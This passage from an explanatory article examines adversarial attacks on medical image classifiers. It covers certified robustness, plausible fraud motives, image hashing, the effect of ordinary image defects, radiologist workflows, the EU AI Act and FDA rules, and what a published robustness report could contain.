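where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. Φ⁻¹ turns that probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The computer can only estimate p from the votes, so it uses a cautious lower estimate and the guarantee holds with high confidence, not with certainty.

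The radius R is an L2 distance, so the guarantee covers only a small change per pixel when every pixel can change. Dividing R by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the size of that change. The table shows it in grey levels for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Standard deviation of the noise | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 64 grey levels (σ = 0.25) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
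| 128 grey levels (σ = 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 255 grey levels (σ = 1) | 0.84 | 1.53 |

To guarantee protection against a change of one grey level, the network would have to classify images correctly through extremely heavy noise. Classifying more noisy copies of each image helps only slightly. Even if 100,000 copies all received the same label, noise of 64 grey levels would guarantee protection only up to about 0.6 grey levels, at 99.9% confidence. A network that takes one greyscale channel instead of three could guarantee protection against changes about 1.7 times as large, because each image contains a third as many values. The smoothed classifier may withstand larger per-pixel changes, but the proof doesn't cover them.

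Heavy noise is a particular problem when the signs of disease are faint. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* applies smoothing to networks that outline organs or lesions, which label each pixel instead of the whole image. Dong and colleagues describe MedRDF, a related method for classifiers that uses a separate program to remove the noise from each copy before the vote. MedRDF doesn't require retraining the diagnostic network, and it gives doctors a score for how robust each answer is.

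## What does this mean for clinical use?

When a change of 1/255 wipes out a network's accuracy, a hospital has two reasons to worry. One is the security risk, which depends on whether anyone has both the means and a reason to attack. The other is that the network may rely on patterns no clinician would use. That would matter even without an attack, because a new scanner or a blurred slide might disturb the same patterns.

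### Who would have a motive?

Finlayson and colleagues argue that people would attack these classifiers for money, and that many of the likely attackers already handle the images at work. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one study they cite put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors and hospitals already choose diagnostic codes that bring in higher payments, and insurers spend heavily on software to detect this. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to require a network's confirmation of some diagnoses before they pay, which would let anyone who could secretly change the network's output influence the payments.

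A real fraud case shows how someone might exploit adversarial perturbations. A dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer had required a network to check every skin photograph before surgery, the doctor could have perturbed the photographs until the network's output supported surgery. Doctors often disagree about borderline lesions, so a fraudster who perturbed only those photographs would be hard to catch even if a human expert reviewed them.

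Drug companies and insurers could also gain from perturbing images. A company testing a cancer drug could perturb chest scans so that a network measured less tumour than was there. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. An insurer could perturb photographs of mildly diseased retinas so that fewer patients qualified for an operation it had to cover.

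However, few of these people could run the white-box attacks that succeed at 1/255. The dermatologist and the drug company control the images but probably don't have the parameters of a network that an insurer or regulator runs. They would have to query it or develop the attack on a substitute network, which takes a larger perturbation. An insurer that runs its own network has the parameters, but it could get the same result by moving the cut-off between "healthy" and "diseased".

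### Would a fraudster need an adversarial perturbation?

An obvious objection to worrying about these attacks is that someone who can alter an image file has simpler ways to commit fraud or cause harm, which take no knowledge of gradients. A dishonest doctor could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma. Someone who wanted to hurt a patient could edit the written report or delete the scan.

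Finlayson and colleagues reply that insurers could detect swapped images. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer's software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search for it among past claims. Either check would make repeated swaps risky, but wouldn't catch a perturbation, because the perturbed image still shows the right patient.

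An attacker could also add a tumour to a scan or erase one. In 2021 Bortsova and colleagues considered this less likely than an adversarial attack, because such edits were hard to control and to make realistic, but image generators have improved since then. Unlike a small perturbation, a convincing fake tumour deceives the radiologist as well as the network.

The reply is therefore strong for most hospitals today, but not for all cases. A perturbation is worth the trouble when a network's answer decides a payment or a treatment, somebody checks that the images are genuine, and the attacker can change the image but not the answer. Finlayson and colleagues' insurance example meets all three conditions, but it depends on insurers adopting networks as the group predicted in 2018.

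### Protecting the file

Finlayson and colleagues recommend protecting the images as well as the network. A scanner could compute a hash of each image, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes, and store that code out of an attacker's reach. The classifier's software would recompute the hash and reject the image if the codes differed. This would catch a change of one grey level as easily as a change of fifty. The software has to check the hash before any resizing or lossy compression, because these change the hash too.

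A hash also doesn't reduce accuracy, unlike most adversarial training. If a defence lowered accuracy by two percentage points, a hospital with 50,000 scans a year would get 1,000 more wrong labels annually, even without an attack. Finlayson and colleagues call this choice between accuracy and protection an ethical one and want developers to state it openly.

Hashing can't help if the tampering happens before the camera records the image. Finlayson and colleagues tested this idea with adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that cover part of an image. They computed each patch over the whole training set to work on any image and at any angle. As a control, they pasted in a shrunken image that the network strongly associated with the wrong label. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent.

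| Patch | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Shrunken real image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |
| Computed on the network itself | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Computed on a separately trained copy | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

They suggest that an ophthalmologist could fix such a patch to the lens of a retinal camera and make every patient appear diseased. But they added the patches to image files and didn't test them on a real lens, where a sticker would probably be out of focus. Anyone who looked at the photographs would also notice the same odd pattern in all of them, so the trick would work only if nobody looked at the images.

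Hospitals might be slow to adopt any of these protections. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most US hospitals still used a dictionary of disease codes from 1978, although a revised version had come out in 1990.

### Attacks and ordinary breaches

Published arguments that adversarial attacks are a threat are based on what could happen. Finlayson and colleagues call their examples hypothetical, and Bortsova and colleagues describe adversarial fraud as a future possibility.

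The incidents that Bortsova and colleagues cite are ordinary breaches. Besides the millions of images on unprotected servers, they mention a 2017 survey that found healthcare data breaches had affected one in four US consumers. They also cite a forecast that, through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The 30% covers all three kinds of attack and all industries.

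Breaches show that outsiders can reach medical images, but they are little evidence of how often anyone tampers with a classifier's input. Stealing scans or encrypting them for ransom doesn't require fooling a classifier, whereas an adversarial attacker has to put altered images back into the hospital's system before the classifier processes them.

An attack could also go unrecorded, because the altered image looks normal and the wrong label looks like one of the classifier's usual mistakes. A hospital could investigate a suspicious case only if it had kept a hash or an untouched copy of the original image.

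### How often do ordinary defects cause errors?

Even without attackers, a hospital has blurred slides, badly exposed X-rays and ageing equipment. In July 2026 Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argued that the worst possible change is a poor guide to these conditions. They measured how likely a network is to give the correct label after a random change:

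R(x, γ) = P[ f(x + δ) = y ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the network, δ a random change drawn from a distribution the experimenter chooses, and γ the largest change allowed. If a network correctly labels 950 of 1,000 randomly blurred copies of a slide, its probabilistic robustness on that slide is about 95%. In a worst-case test, the same slide counts as a failure because at least one permitted change produces a wrong label.

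The two measures can give opposite results. For perturbations of one grey level, the illustrative network with a margin of 5 has a probabilistic robustness to random noise of nearly 100%, but an attack of the same size changes the label it assigns.

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on PathMNIST tissue images with six kinds of defect. On clean images, ResNet-18 was 90.68% accurate, and ResNet-50 did slightly better. The table gives the probabilistic robustness, in percent, for four of the defects.

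| Defect | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20 | 40.74 |
| Defocus | 66.03 | 72.32 |
| Brightness, up | 62.84 | 67.91 |
| Brightness, down | 76.83 | 77.03 |
| Colour saturation | 77.03 | 76.89 |

Motion blur caused the most errors, with both networks misclassifying about 60% of the images. Pixelation and stain changes caused fewer errors. ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images but slightly less accurate when the colours changed.

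These percentages depend on which defects the researchers chose and how severe they made them, so a hospital should not expect the same error rates. Images in this collection are also normally only 28 pixels wide, so a blur of a few pixels destroys much of the detail. Mouton and colleagues found an accuracy of about 25% on the same collection with a different network and mixture of defects. To estimate a real error rate, a hospital would have to measure how often each defect occurs in its own images.

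### Does fragility under attack predict failure at another hospital?

Zhang and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their experiment can't show whether the networks that are easiest to attack also fail most often on ordinary images. The best evidence for a link is that the adversarially trained networks of Mouton and colleagues usually performed better on damaged images than normally trained ones. But on X-rays from another institution, the adversarially trained network of Han and colleagues had no advantage, though it may have lost much of its robustness because it used the scaling values for clean images.

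A change of scanner usually reduces a classifier's performance far less than an attack does. Borra and colleagues describe a prostate cancer study of 5,478 MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers trained a network on scans from one manufacturer or protocol and tested it on others, the AUC fell by an average of 0.05. White-box attacks have reduced the AUC of other medical networks to zero, although a change of scanner can alter pixels by much more than one grey level.

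An attacker chooses the direction of every change, while a scanner's changes wouldn't be expected to follow the network's slopes. But even a weak match with the slopes can cause errors. Suppose a new scanner changes every pixel value in the illustrative network's image by ten grey levels. If the directions are random, the margin typically moves by about 0.15. If 55% of the changes lower the margin and 45% raise it, the margin falls by 5.9 and the label changes.

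A scanner can also introduce variation that the training images never contained. In the two-number example of a tilted boundary, the second number was 0 in every training image, and the classifier multiplied it by 100. If a new scanner raised that number to 0.02, every score would rise by 2, and a classifier that made no errors in any test at the original hospital would mislabel every image whose first number was −1.

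A network's vulnerability to attack is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't measure how well the network will perform at other hospitals. Attacks show that small changes to an image in some directions cause serious errors, but only images from a new scanner can show whether that scanner changes them in those directions. Researchers could test whether vulnerability predicts performance elsewhere by attacking several networks with similar accuracy on unaltered images, then checking whether those fooled by the smallest perturbations lose the most accuracy at other hospitals.

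### Advising a radiologist or reading alone

The harm from a wrong label depends on who acts on it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and an attack makes the classifier miss 10 of them.

| How the hospital works | Collapsed lungs missed because of the attack |
|---|---|
| The classifier reads alone | 10 |
| A radiologist opens only the X-rays that the classifier flags | 10 |
| A radiologist who finds 90% of collapsed lungs reads every X-ray first | about 1 |

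A radiologist protects patients only by looking at the images that the classifier calls normal. When the radiologist sees the classifier's answer first, the protection is probably only partial, because people tend to accept a computer's answer. Borra and colleagues call this automation bias and warn that it may be worse when doctors can't see how a network reached its conclusion. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show radiologists attacked images together with the network's wrong answers.

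Having a radiologist read the image independently of the classifier helps more against an attack than against poor image quality. A perturbation of one grey level doesn't visibly change the image, so the radiologist is no more likely than usual to miss a collapsed lung. Blur makes the image harder to read for both the radiologist and the classifier, so they may well miss the same cases.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first device to make a diagnosis from images without a clinician's input, for eye disease caused by diabetes. The FDA (2026) has since asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The FDA's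 paper isn't guidance and doesn't deal with ordinary image classifiers, but the same two criteria apply to them.

### What do the rules require?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, names adversarial examples. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers of these systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. They must also make the systems as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies in the environment, which could cover blurred slides and unfamiliar scanners. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full wording.

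It is less clear how far the article covers insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but the dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' example would be authorised to submit photographs. The part about adversarial examples is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so developers would be unwise to ignore insiders.

These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

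| High-risk AI system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028 (Morgan Lewis, *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, 2026). A classifier that reaches the market before then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. Some hospitals could therefore keep using an older classifier that nobody has tested against an attack.

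The rules may change again before 2028. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for medical devices into device law, but member states insisted on keeping both sets of rules, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of the industry association MedTech Europe. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act works with product laws.

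The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the main US document on this subject and contains recommendations for the whole life of a device. The FDA published it as a draft in January 2025, and it was still a draft in July 2026, marked "Not for implementation". The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance plans, which has lower priority than the A-list. The FDA also has separate guidance on medical device cybersecurity. FDA guidance is generally non-binding, so neither document can require a manufacturer's device to withstand an attack of a particular strength.

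Article 15 is binding, but it contains no perturbation budget, list of attacks or minimum accuracy under attack. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Developers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't specify that this includes accuracy under attack. Technical standards could supply these details, but they are late, and the EU gave that delay as one reason for postponing the duties.

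A single perturbation budget for all devices would be hard to justify, because its meaning depends on the bit depth and size of the images. A rule could instead require every developer to publish the same set of measurements.

### What should a robustness report contain?

The table shows what such a report could look like for an invented chest X-ray classifier. All the numbers are made up.

| Item | Example |
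|---|---|
| Pixel scale and bit depth | 12-bit X-rays, converted to a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white); all budgets refer to this scale |
| Where the change enters | At the network's input, after resizing; repeated on the stored file, with rounding |
| Attacks | PGD with 100 steps of ε/10 and five random starts, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin; Square Attack with 5,000 tries |
| Clean performance | 225 of 250 collapsed lungs found (90.0%); 4,475 of 4,750 clear X-rays correct (94.2%) |
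| Collapsed lungs still found under white-box attack | 0.1/255: 180; 0.3/255: 81; 0.5/255: 27; 1/255: 2; 2/255: 0 |
| Clear X-rays still correct under white-box attack | 0.1/255: 4,117; 0.3/255: 2,685; 0.5/255: 1,253; 1/255: 134; 2/255: 0 |
| Collapsed lungs still found under transfer attack, 4/255 | Same design and images: 63; same design, other patients: 139; different design, other patients: 187 |
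| Ordinary changes | Results for blur and exposure, and for two hospitals that supplied no training images |

The perturbation budgets must start well below 1/255 because many undefended networks have already failed by then. If the report began at 1/255, a network that failed just below that budget would look the same as one that failed at 0.1/255. Saving an image as an 8-bit file may round away the smallest changes, so the report also needs separate results for stored images. Those results show what an attacker could do with a file, while the unrounded results are better for comparing networks.

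Separate counts for diseased and healthy patients show whether an attack hides disease or only causes false alarms. A single accuracy figure can't show this when 95% of the X-rays are clear. Counts also let readers calculate the attack success rate and see how few images the result for diseased patients is based on.

The report has to give the number and size of the attack's steps, because both affect the result. It should count an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeded on it, and explain any case where Square Attack did better than PGD.

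Bortsova and colleagues recommend testing transfer attacks with several kinds of difference between the attacker's network and the target. In the invented report, the classifier still detects 187 collapsed lungs when the attacker uses a different design and other patients' images, but only 63 when the attacker has a close copy of the classifier. A developer who published only the first result would make the product look much safer than it would be if its design became known.

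Publishing the design could help an attacker train a closer copy. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of security-critical systems to keep design specifications private, whereas Finlayson and colleagues expect most designs to become public because reviewers and doctors need to examine them. A developer can still publish useful transfer results by describing each substitute only by how it compares with the product, for example as "same design, other patients", and can give the design itself to the regulator in confidence.
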